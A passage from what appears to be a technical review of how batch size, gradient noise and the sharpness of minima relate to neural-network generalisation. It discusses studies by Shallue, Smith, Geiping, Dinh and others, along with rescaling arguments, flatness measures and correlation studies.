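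Masters and Luschi left out momentum to isolate the effect of the learning rate. Shallue and colleagues found that this choice matters when they repeated part of the study with an eight-layer residual network. With plain SGD, increasing the batch size proportionally reduced the number of updates needed only up to a batch size of 16, as Masters and Luschi's results implied, but with a form of momentum it did so up to 256.

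### Equal tuning at every batch size

Shallue and colleagues ran the largest study of the question. They trained 168,160 models on seven data sets of images and text, usually with 100 trials for each combination of network, optimiser, data set and batch size. Each trial used a different learning rate and, in most cases, a different momentum. For each batch size, they recorded the smallest number of updates that reached a chosen error on held-out data.

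The curve had the same shape every time. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of updates needed. Then each doubling helped less, until a larger batch made no difference. Doubling stopped halving the updates at a batch size between 16 and 8,192, depending on the task, and the largest useful batch was between about 512 and 65,536. Increasing the batch size never increased the number of updates needed. Lee and Jaggi (2020), in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, also tuned all the settings and found a similar general trend across data sets, networks and optimisers.

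Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches had lower error when the number of updates was fixed, while smaller batches did when the number of epochs was fixed. On two simple image tasks, which they trained until further training brought almost no improvement, the best results at different batch sizes were nearly the same. Neither linear nor square-root scaling with batch size reliably predicted the best learning rate, which fell at the largest batch sizes on some tasks. A study that tunes the learning rate at one batch size and uses a scaling rule to set it at the others therefore favours the batch size it tuned.

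They report no evidence that larger batches necessarily harm performance on new data, but their ImageNet experiment qualifies this finding. With batches above 16,384, a 50-layer residual network could not reach their target of 25% error until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right class. Stronger weight decay and random noise added to the gradients had not worked. Label smoothing reduced overfitting and lowered the error by up to one percentage point with large batches, but had no apparent effect with small ones. Some of the benefit of small batches in that network was therefore regularisation, which another regulariser could supply.

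The study's results on depth don't suggest that large batches do more harm to deeper networks. Among fully connected networks on MNIST, the shallower one seemed less able to use large batches. On ImageNet, the 50-layer residual network kept benefiting from larger batches well after an 11-layer VGG network had stopped, although the VGG network also lacked batch normalisation and skip connections. In transformers, depth had little effect.

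### A gap that equal updates do not close

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found the strongest evidence that small batches still help. They gave every batch size the same 9,765 updates and searched for the best learning rate at each one. The network was a 16-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation over groups of 64. They trained it 15 times at each learning rate and averaged the best 12 runs:

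| Batch size | Epochs | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 94.7% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Accuracy at a batch size of 4,096, which Hoffer and colleagues used, was only 0.2 points below the best, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Accuracy fell steeply only between batch sizes of 8,192 and 16,384, the latter about a third of the training set. The largest batch was five points below the best despite a lower training loss, so poor fit to the training data cannot be the reason. Smith and colleagues also found that fewer updates did not improve accuracy at 16,384, which rules out training for too long.

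They explain the pattern by dividing batch sizes into two regimes. With small batches, noise limits the learning rate, and the best rate rises in proportion to the batch size. With large batches, the sharpness sets a stability limit that caps the learning rate. Increasing the batch size further then reduces the noise below its useful level, because the learning rate cannot rise to compensate. In a separate experiment with 200 epochs for every batch size, the best learning rate for plain SGD rose with the batch size up to 512 and then stayed constant, and test accuracy began to fall at the same point.

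In another experiment, they kept the batch size at 64 and increased the training time from 50 to 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold, but the rate that gave the highest test accuracy only halved. If noise were only a nuisance, the best rate for test accuracy should also have fallen much further, because a longer run has time to train at a lower rate. The result suggests that some noise early in training helps the network on new data, however long the run lasts.

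Smith and colleagues say that their conclusions hold only for the networks and the learning rate schedule they used. They tuned the learning rate but kept the weight decay fixed, so the experiment does not show whether other regularisation would have closed the gap for the largest batches.

Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022), in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, also argue that longer training and higher learning rates do not remove the gap. They look for the cause in a layer's outputs, arranged as a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each example in the batch. The table's singular values measure how independent the columns are. If the entries were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected smallest singular value would be at least √(neurons) − √(examples), which for a layer of 512 neurons is 14.6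 with 64 examples and 2.6 with 400. When the smallest singular value is close to zero, small changes in the outputs can correspond to large changes in the weights, which would make training erratic.

Oyedotun and colleagues report that this loss of independence occurs with larger batches and higher training loss. Their derivation assumes a linear network and a batch smaller than the layer. In a matrix of random numbers, the smallest singular value rises again once the batch is much larger than the layer, so the argument doesn't easily extend to batches of thousands of examples in narrow layers.

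### Training with no randomness at all

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, took the batch size to its limit. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. SGD with batches of 128 reached 95.70% test accuracy, and the same settings with the full batch reached 75.42%. They closed the difference in stages:

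| Method | Epochs | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Plus gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Plus gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Plus a stronger form of the penalty | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

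Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 0.25. Full-batch training runs close to the edge of stability, where the loss sometimes spikes. Clipping acts like a smaller learning rate at those moments and leaves the rate high the rest of the time.

With clipping, the training loss came close to that of SGD, but test error was still about 6%, against 4% for SGD. Because the networks fitted the training data about equally well, the remaining two points were a gap in generalisation. Geiping and colleagues removed it by explicitly adding a penalty on large mini-batch gradients, which SGD, in theory, already adds to its loss. They computed the penalty over fixed blocks of 128 images, and then of 32 for the stronger form. Adding it to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already applies it.

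These runs still used random flips and shifts of the images. To remove that last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on the enlarged set. Full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

The result answers Smith and colleagues only in part. Noise helps in the ordinary recipe, but a fixed penalty can replace it, so a network doesn't need random batches to generalise well. Simple noise cannot always replace the noise from random batches, since two ways of adding random noise to the full gradient gave only 61.41% and 79.25%. By contrast, Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, report that large batches generalise even better than small ones with their method of increasing SGD's own noise. The form of the noise seems to matter as well as its amount.

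The same corrections helped deeper networks. A 50-layer residual network reached only 55.03% with unmodified full-batch training but 96.06% with the full recipe, compared with 95.65% with SGD. A 152-layer network reached 96.21% with the full recipe, compared with 95.80% with SGD. Geiping and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for the 18-layer network unchanged.

Their plots of the loss along a random line also look flatter after clipping and the penalty, which fits step 3. But such plots measure sharpness poorly, and the corrections changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot separate any benefit of flatness from the recipe's other effects.

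### Critical batch size and data seen only once

A simple calculation explains why the choice of budget matters so much. Let |G|² be the squared length of the full gradient and S the total variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The squared length of a batch gradient is then |G|² + S/B on average. If the loss has a curvature of k, one update is expected to lower it by

η|G|² − ½kη²(|G|² + S/B)

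With the best learning rate, this becomes

(|G|² / 2k) × 1 / (1 + N/B), where N = S/|G|²

N is the gradient noise scale. The number of updates needed is proportional to 1 + N/B, and the number of examples processed is proportional to B + N. For N = 1,000, the costs relative to the lowest possible are:

| Batch size | Updates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
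| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 101 |

Shallue and colleagues found that small batches perform better when the number of examples processed is fixed, and large batches perform better when the number of updates is fixed. The critical batch size is around N. Below it, a larger batch greatly reduces the number of updates needed, with little extra computation. Above it, most of the extra examples are wasted. The calculation concerns only how fast the loss falls, so it doesn't predict which minimum training reaches.

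*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) shows how to measure N with almost no extra computation when many processors share a batch. Each processor already has the gradient for its own examples, and averaging these gives the gradient for the whole batch. Suppose the gradient's squared length is 11 for batches of 100 and 2 for the combined batch of 1,000. Then |G|² + S/100 = 11 and |G|² + S/1,000 = 2, which give S = 1,000 and |G|² = 1, so N = S/|G|² = 1,000. The measured value depends on the learning rate, so the run must use a well-tuned one.

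N can change during a run. If the full gradient shrinks while the gradients of individual examples still point in different directions, N grows and larger batches become worthwhile. N can also vary with depth. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the average gradient shrinks relative to its spread as networks get deeper, much faster in plain networks than in residual ones. By this measure, deep plain networks should need larger batches to get a useful signal.

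The largest useful batch also depends on the optimiser. In Shallue and colleagues' experiments, momentum made no difference at small batch sizes but made much larger batches useful. Smith and colleagues explain that a method designed to cope with uneven curvature can help only when curvature is the limit, which happens at large batch sizes. Muon, an optimiser that several developers of large language models adopted in 2025, evens out the size of its updates across the directions of each weight matrix. By the same reasoning, its advantage should be greatest with large batches.

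Comparisons at equal epochs also mean something different for language models, because many runs on very large data sets end before one pass is complete. The largest data set in Shallue and colleagues' study held 25.8 billion sentences of web text, and a single pass with batches of 8,192 sentences would take over three million updates. The developer instead fixes the number of words to process, and the question is how large the batch can be before some of them are wasted.

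When a model sees each text about once, every batch is new to it, so the loss on a batch before the update measures performance on unseen text, except for passages that the data set repeats. Almost no train-test gap can open, and gradient noise has little memorisation to prevent. A large-batch model makes fewer updates in one pass, so if it scores worse, that is mostly because its training has not gone as far. Shallue and colleagues saw this with transformers trained on 30 million news sentences, where performance was still improving at the end of every practical run and the largest training budget gave the lowest error.

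## Does sharpness belong to the network or to how its weights are written?

Many different settings of a network's weights give the same function from inputs to answers. Two such settings make the same mistakes on new data, so a difference in sharpness between them cannot affect test error. Dinh and colleagues showed that in ReLU networks this difference can be arbitrarily large.

### One function at any sharpness

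The smallest example has two positive weights. A ReLU neuron multiplies its input by a, and an output weight multiplies the result by b. If the only training example has input 1 and answer 1, the loss is

½(ab − 1)²

and it is zero wherever ab = 1. At such a point the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in its other two places, so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The sharpness is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1. Both networks give the same output for every input.

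Rescaling any ReLU network with a hidden layer has the same effect. If one layer's weights are multiplied by α and the next layer's are divided by α to compensate, the curvature along each weight in the first of these layers is divided by α², so shrinking a layer tenfold makes its curvatures 100 times larger. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the curvature along any single weight, so rescaling can make it arbitrarily large unless the Hessian at the minimum is entirely zero.

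In a deeper network one can shrink all the layers but one and enlarge the remaining layer to compensate. Dinh and colleagues prove that this can push many eigenvalues above any chosen limit at once, at least as many as the number of nonzero eigenvalues minus the number of weights in the smallest layer. In a hypothetical network with ten layers of 100 weights and 900 nonzero eigenvalues, that is at least 800. Sharpness measures that ignore a few steep directions therefore have the same problem.

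The oldest definition of flatness, the size of the connected region where the loss stays low, fails in the opposite way because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. In the two-weight example, the loss stays below 0.005 wherever ab is between 0.9 and 1.1. This region is an endless strip along the curve ab = 1. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is about 0.46, and each tenfold increase in a adds another 0.46.

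The general proof starts from a small box of low-loss weights around the minimum. Doubling a and halving b moves the box and makes it twice as long and half as wide, so its area stays the same. Repeating the step gives infinitely many boxes that do not overlap. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, a single box can grow without limit. With 100 weights in the first layer and 10 in the second, each step multiplies the box's volume by 2⁹⁰.

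Keskar and colleagues' measure, the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the minimum, has a similar weakness. If one shrinks the first layer until its length is at most the neighbourhood's radius, the neighbourhood includes a network whose first layer is zero. That network gives the same answer to every input, so the highest loss is at least that of the best constant answer.

Large-batch minima were also sharper by the version of the measure that searches only along random directions, and Dinh and colleagues could not construct the same counterexample for it. But this version is also vulnerable in networks that divide out the length of their weights. Weight normalisation, for example, writes a neuron's weights as s × v/|v|, so the length of v doesn't affect the output. The longer v is, the less a fixed-size step in v changes the output, in random directions as well as in the worst one.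 Batch normalisation has much the same effect, and all six of Keskar and colleagues' networks used it.

Rewriting the weights in ways other than rescaling can also change sharpness. Suppose a loss has two minima, at w = 1 and w = 8, both with curvature 1. If we write w as u³ and train u instead, the minima are at u = 1 and u = 2. This multiplies the curvature at each minimum by (dw/du)² = (3u²)², so it becomes 9 at the first and 144 at the second, although the function at each minimum has not changed. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness means little unless one also specifies how the weights are written.

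### How weight decay reversed a comparison

Ordinary training also changes the size of the weights, even when nobody rescales them by hand. Li and colleagues trained a 9-layer VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using batches of 128 and 8,192 images for the same number of epochs. They plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions, as Keskar and colleagues had done. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution lay in a much wider valley than the large-batch one. With weight decay, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one. Small batches gave lower test error in both cases.

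The cause was the size of the weights. Without weight decay, the weights grow steadily during training, and the small-batch run ends up with larger weights because it makes 64 times as many updates. With weight decay, the extra updates shrink the weights more, so the small-batch run ends up with smaller weights. When Li and colleagues plotted weight size against the number of updates instead of epochs, it changed at the same pace for both batch sizes.

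Batch normalisation makes a network's outputs independent of the scale of its weights, but the measured curvature still depends on that scale. Dividing a solution's weights by three makes its curvature nine times higher.

Li and colleagues found the same problem with a 56-layer residual network, again on CIFAR-10. Its test errors were:

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Batches of 128 | Batches of 4,096 |
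|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 8.26% | 13.93% |
| SGD | 0.0005 | 5.89% | 10.59% |
| Adam | none | 9.55% | 14.30% |
| Adam | 0.0005 | 7.67% | 12.36% |

The large-batch network did 4.7 to 5.7 points worse in every row, so the cause of the gap, unlike the uncorrected plots, does not reverse direction with weight decay.

With filter normalisation, which scales each step to the size of the trained filters, the VGG network's large-batch minima looked sharper than the small-batch minima both with and without weight decay, but the differences were much smaller than in the uncorrected plots. Normalising whole layers instead of single filters was not enough, since in one case the flatter-looking minimum had the higher test error. The plots show random slices, which can miss the steepest directions, so they support a modest difference in sharpness between the two batch sizes but cannot measure its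 size.

This also weakens the evidence from the large sharpness ratios in Keskar and colleagues' tables. The size of their search box barely depends on a weight's size when that weight is much smaller than 1. Their small-batch runs also moved much further from the starting weights, so they probably ended with larger weights, which would make their minima look flatter even if nothing else differed.

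### Does training reach the rescaled points?

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, a 2026 preprint, draws the strongest conclusion from rescaling, arguing that sharpness cannot cause anything because one can inflate the Hessian a hundredfold without changing a prediction. It proposes replacing sharpness with a quantity called weakness, which is defined by what the network does rather than by how its weights encode it.

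The usual reply is that training doesn't reach the artificial points. Because of the 2/η limit, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 cannot settle where the sharpness is above 20. That allows a = b = 1 but rules out a = 10, b = 0.1. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) lists several theoretical papers that extend this idea to SGD, where a large step size also restricts training to flat minima. The initial weights matter too, since weights that start nearly equal tend to stay nearly equal.

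The reply defeats the claim that rescaling makes sharpness irrelevant. Sharpness could still be related to test error among the networks training produces, even though one can build a sharp copy of a good network. But comparisons of raw curvature can still mislead. In the two-weight example, a learning rate of 0.1 allows every solution with a between about 0.22 and 4.47. These solutions all compute the same function, yet their sharpness ranges from 2 to 20. Li and colleagues' reversal also happened at points that ordinary training reached.

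Raw sharpness is also still the right measure for some purposes. Whether a learning rate is too high depends on the curvature in the weights that the optimiser updates, so a copy of a network rescaled to be sharper is harder to train. Raw sharpness is a problem only when it is used to predict performance on new data.

### Measuring changes in proportion to the weights

One remedy is to let each weight move in proportion to its own size. Kwon and colleagues introduced this approach, called adaptive sharpness, in 2021. It modifies sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers both the loss at the current weights and the worst loss near them.

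In the two-weight example, let a change by a fraction s and b by a fraction t. The loss becomes

½((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)² ≈ ½(s + t)²

and neither a nor b appears in it. The largest curvature with respect to s and t is 2, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. However, *FAM* (2023) points out that no theory connects adaptive sharpness to generalisation. The measure also treats each weight separately, so it can still change when a rewriting mixes the weights instead of scaling them.

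Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, supply a theory for a related measure. They split a network into the part that computes features φ(x) from the input, a layer with weights w, and everything after that layer, g. For any matrix A,

g(w(φ(x) + Aφ(x))) = g((w + wA)φ(x))

If A increases every feature by 1%, for example, the effect is the same as increasing every weight in the layer by 1%. So a network that tolerates small proportional changes to these weights also tolerates small changes in its features.

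This matters for a new image if some training image has the same label and nearly the same features. Petzka and colleagues divide the gap between test and training loss into two parts. One part measures how well small neighbourhoods around the training examples represent the real data, and the other measures how much the loss changes within those neighbourhoods. When the neighbourhoods represent the data well, the second part makes up nearly all of the gap, and relative flatness approximates that part.

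For a layer with a single neuron, relative flatness is the squared length of the weight vector times the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight. For weight a in the small example, this is a² × b², which equals 1 at every solution. Rescaling a layer or a single neuron doesn't change the measure.

The theory assumes that the labels contain no noise, that training has reached a local minimum, and that nearby points in feature space have the same label. The last assumption is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs but fails for tasks where a small change in the input often changes the right answer. The general bound also gets weaker as the number of features grows.

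### The dispute over relative flatness in 2026

*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) treats relative flatness as the solution to the rescaling problem. It also says that relative flatness may be necessary for good generalisation, citing an experiment by Han and colleagues (2025) in which networks pushed away from flat solutions took much longer to generalise.

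Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, objects that this experiment used an approximation of flatness that can change when the weights are rewritten, even if the network's predictions stay the same. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights per class, which it uses to compute a score for that class from the features. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same numbers to every row shifts all the scores for a given input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

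For example, exact relative flatness in the last layer is the squared length of the features times the variance of the weight matrix's rows, with each class counted by its probability. Adding the same numbers to every row changes neither that variance nor the probabilities. It does change the practical approximation, which replaces the variance with the squared length of all the weights times a factor that depends only on the probabilities. With two classes and one feature, rows of 1 and −1 give the same probabilities as rows of 0 and −2, but the squared length is 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Opazo proves that setting one class's row to zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles the approximation on average compared with rows centred on zero.

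Ordinary training does not move the weights far in this direction. In five residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the approximation started at 1.10 to 1.12 times its value for centred rows, and weight decay moved it towards 1. This supports the reply that artificial points are rare in practice.

Training with the approximation as a penalty can make networks with matching predictions disagree. Opazo took 45 pairs of such networks and shifted the last layer of one network in each pair until the approximation was 100 times as large. After a single identical update that included the penalty, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. In the five residual networks, some class probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. With the centred version, the networks in each pair still agreed almost exactly.

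Opazo also tested whether the size of the approximation matters by itself. In each of five pairs of training runs, one run kept the approximation about 100 times as large as in the other, using a shift that didn't affect the predictions. Both runs in each pair began to generalise at the same time.

The evidence that flatness is necessary is therefore weaker than it looked, but Opazo's longer experiments do not refute the claim. On CIFAR-10, networks pushed away from flatness by the original approximation trailed the controls by 10.6 points of accuracy, then gained 11.9 points after the penalty was removed and the optimiser's settings changed as scheduled. Their accuracy was suppressed and then recovered, but they did not consistently show a clear delay after memorising their training data. Centring the rows only partly repairs the approximation, since in small transformers the centred version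 was still over 100 times the exact value.

*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that rescaling is only one way to rewrite a transformer's weights without changing the network's output. In an attention layer, for example, two weight matrices act only through their product, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the second. A sharpness measure that corrects only for the size of weights or neurons does not account for this.

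### Measuring changes in the predictions

A different remedy measures distance by how much the network's predictions change, using the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of the gradients of the log-probabilities the network assigns to answers. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the sum of the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher matrix and H the Hessian. Stretching the weights in some direction changes both matrices in the same way, and the changes cancel. This holds for any smooth one-to-one change of variables, including replacing w with u³.

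The method has a problem in exactly the networks that rescaling affects. Moving along the curve ab = 1 changes no prediction, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction and no inverse. Ahmed and colleagues assume in their proofs that the inverse exists, and in their experiments they add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They also keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, because the full matrix is too large for real networks. They acknowledge that the quantity they measure is only approximately unaffected by rewriting the weights.

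In practice, the Fisher-based measure also adds little information beyond the ordinary sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It was always about 430 to 500 times that sum across the paper's six comparisons of batch size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the learning-rate experiment on CIFAR-10, the learning rate that gave the lowest Fisher-based sharpness also gave the worst accuracy, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The paper's theoretical link to test loss doesn't support the measure either, because the bound as printed has sharpness in the denominator and so gives sharper minima a better guarantee.

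Another approach treats all the weight settings that give the same function as a single point and measures curvature on the resulting quotient space. In the two-weight example, the product p = ab can replace the two weights. The loss is then ½(p − 1)², which has a curvature of 1 however p is split between a and b. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general case for defining gradients and curvature on the quotient space.

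Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, connects this kind of flatness to both training and test error. Suppose a network fits its data exactly under squared-error loss, and small deviations from the solution do not grow on average under SGD. Then the sum of the curvatures on the quotient space is at most

2B/η

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 2,560 for batches of 128 and 81,920 for batches of 4,096. Small batches therefore guarantee a flatter solution, although a large-batch run may also find one. Miyagawa then proves that flatness limits how fast the network's output changes around the training inputs, and that this limits the error on new inputs close to them.

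The proof applies to an idealised SGD that moves on the quotient space, whereas real SGD updates the original weights. The curvature also depends on how distance is measured in that space. If the right answer is 10 instead of 1, the curvature is 1 measured in p but 100 measured in the logarithm of p. The last step has a similar weakness, because changing the units of the inputs changes how fast the output varies with them, as Dinh and colleagues already pointed out. Miyagawa's tests use two-layer networks and 25 training examples, and he describes the evidence for deep networks as limited.

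Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, remove the scale of the curvatures from their measure. They divide each of a layer's Hessian eigenvalues by their sum and measure how uneven the resulting shares are. Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and so do 400 and 100. Rescaling a layer therefore doesn't change its score, but neither does a real difference in overall steepness, so a layer with two curvatures of 0.001 scores the same as one with two curvatures of 1,000. In the 2025 preprint, they note that the measure can still change under non-linear rewriting, and describe this kind of invariance as "necessary, but not sufficient" for a link with generalisation.

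### Networks of different depth

The argument about depth needs a measure that works across networks with different numbers of layers, which is harder than correcting for rescaling. A chain of 100 one-weight layers, all with weight 1, computes the same function as the two-weight network. The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 | 100 layers, all weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
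| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 100 |
| Largest curvature for proportional changes | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Relative flatness of one layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature in the product of the weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Letting weights move in proportion to their size removes the effect of rescaling but not that of depth. Increasing every weight by 1% raises the output by 2% in the two-layer network and by 170% in the 100-layer one. The single-layer and quotient measures give the same value in all three cases, but the layers of real networks behave differently from one another, so the choice of layer can affect the comparison.

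Since the function in the table never changes, Yao and colleagues' finding that the largest eigenvalue grew with depth is weak evidence for step 4. Li and colleagues' plots of deep plain networks are less affected by this problem because they also use filter normalisation. But the plots show how rough the wider surface is, and are a poor measure of sharpness at the minimum.

Sharpness comparisons within one architecture are more reliable, provided the runs also have the same weight decay and a similar number of updates, or the measure corrects for the size of the weights. Under those conditions, the claim that large batches end at sharper minima holds despite the rescaling objection, but the difference is smaller than Keskar and colleagues' ratios, which range from 9 to 223.

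## Does sharpness predict test accuracy?

Step 3, "sharp minima generalise worse", can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that, among networks trained with one recipe, the sharper ones tend to do worse on new data. It could also mean that sharpness predicts which networks generalise better even when their training recipes differ, or that flattening a minimum improves test accuracy. Step 4 needs a relation that holds across networks of different depths.

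### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three choices for each of seven settings, or 2,187 combinations. They aimed to stop every run at a training loss of 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise help to predict the train-test gap. They then computed more than 40 measures that theorists or experimenters had linked to generalisation.

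They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the higher value also has the larger train-test gap. τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a measure that ranks 75% of pairs correctly scores 0.5, and guessing scores 0.

To measure sharpness, they moved the weights in the worst direction they could find until the training error reached 10%. The shorter the distance, the sharper the minimum. One version moves all weights on the same scale and also takes the overall size of the weights into account. The other moves each weight in proportion to its own size. The table gives the correlation with the train-test gap when only one setting changes, and then for all the networks together:

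| What varies | Sharpness, same scale for all weights | Sharpness, in proportion to each weight | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.824 | −0.909 |
| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.741 | 0 |
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.570 | 0 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Width | 0.185 | 0.269 | −0.171 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Everything | 0.400 | 0.484 | −0.175 |

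Sharpness measures did best overall. The proportional version of sharpness scored 0.516, averaged over the seven settings. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true generalisation gap plus a random error of about two percentage points, which scored 0.487. Several measures based on the size of the weights ranked the networks backwards, including one built from the largest singular value of each layer, which scored −0.537.

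The scores for all networks together are less impressive. The noisy yardstick scored 0.714, far above 0.484. A hypothetical measure based on each network's depth, and random in every other respect, would score 0.362, only a little below the 0.400 for the first version of sharpness.

In the depth row, sharpness predicted the gap well in this study, but the effect of depth was the opposite of the one that step 4 describes. The number of weights, which grows with depth, has a correlation of −0.909 with the gap, so the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of the comparisons. Sharpness ranked the gap correctly in about 91% of them, so in at least 86% the deeper network must also have been at the flatter minimum by this measure.

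### Measures that fail in particular settings

An average can hide a setting in which a measure always fails. For example, a measure that is always right in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in the tenth is right 90% of the time on average, but does worse than chance in the tenth. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) therefore looked at the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*.

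They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and varied the depth, width, learning rate and amount of training data. Each comparison used two combinations of settings that differed in one respect. Each combination was trained from ten random starts, giving 100 pairs of networks per comparison. After dropping comparisons in which random variation obscured the difference in the generalisation gap, they evaluated 24 measures adapted from Jiang and colleagues' list on over 1.6 million pairs.

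Each of the 24 measures was wrong on all the pairs in at least one comparison. Most predicted the effect of more training data well, and those based on the size of the weights best predicted the effect of the learning rate. The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and on CIFAR-10 no measure did much better than chance, even on average. One flatness measure, which randomly changes each weight in proportion to its size, did well when the depth rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Almost all of this measure's failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

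Width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons rose above the noise. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out noisy comparisons, which may explain part of the disagreement. Most of their networks also used dropout, while those of Dziugaite and colleagues did not. Sharpness therefore seems to predict the effect of depth in some networks but not others, which makes it a weak basis for step 4.

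### One recipe and many recipes

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, extended the test to transformers and larger data sets, using adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not change. They checked whether sharpness correlated strongly with test error, or whether the flattest networks were at least among the best, even if some sharp networks were good too.

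They began with 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Test error ranged widely, from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. They then tested 72 versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. All but one had been fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify which of these did best on ordinary ImageNet images. On shifted data, such as sketches of the same objects, the flatter models consistently did worse.

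The last group was 50 copies of BERT, Google's language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in their random seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on one part of a test designed to expose shortcuts, their error ranged from 45% to 95%. Yet no correlation between sharpness and error exceeded 0.04.

Most of these models had not fully fitted their training data, which might have distorted the measurement. So Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 18-layer residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. For the residual networks, sharpness closely tracked test error among those trained with the same augmentation and use of mixup (training on blends of two images). Across all the training recipes, the correlation between sharpness and test error was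 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three networks from one recipe have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 10%, 11% and 12%, while three from a better recipe have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 5%, 6% and 7%. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 within each recipe but −0.2 across all six networks, because every network from the better recipe is both sharper and more accurate than every network from the other.

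The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation between sharpness and test error, even within a single training recipe, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold often had the same test error.

One reason is that sharpness largely reflects the learning rate. Higher rates gave flatter minima in both kinds of network, as the 2/η limit would suggest. A high learning rate usually helps a residual network trained from scratch, so flatter minima go with higher accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP at a high learning rate overwrites features that it learned from a much larger data set and that make it robust to unusual images, so flatter minima go with worse results.

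*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* by Abdollahpoorrostam (2024) found the same reversal in nine fine-tuned CLIP models tested on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The study mixes the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, which sometimes gives a model better than either. Sharpness over the whole network did not predict when this works. The sharpness of single layers was a better predictor, but unexpectedly, the mixtures failed when some layer was almost flat. Setting a random half of that layer's weights to zero prevented the failure. The detailed layer measurements cover only four models and use the test images themselves, so the method needs data from the test it is meant to predict.

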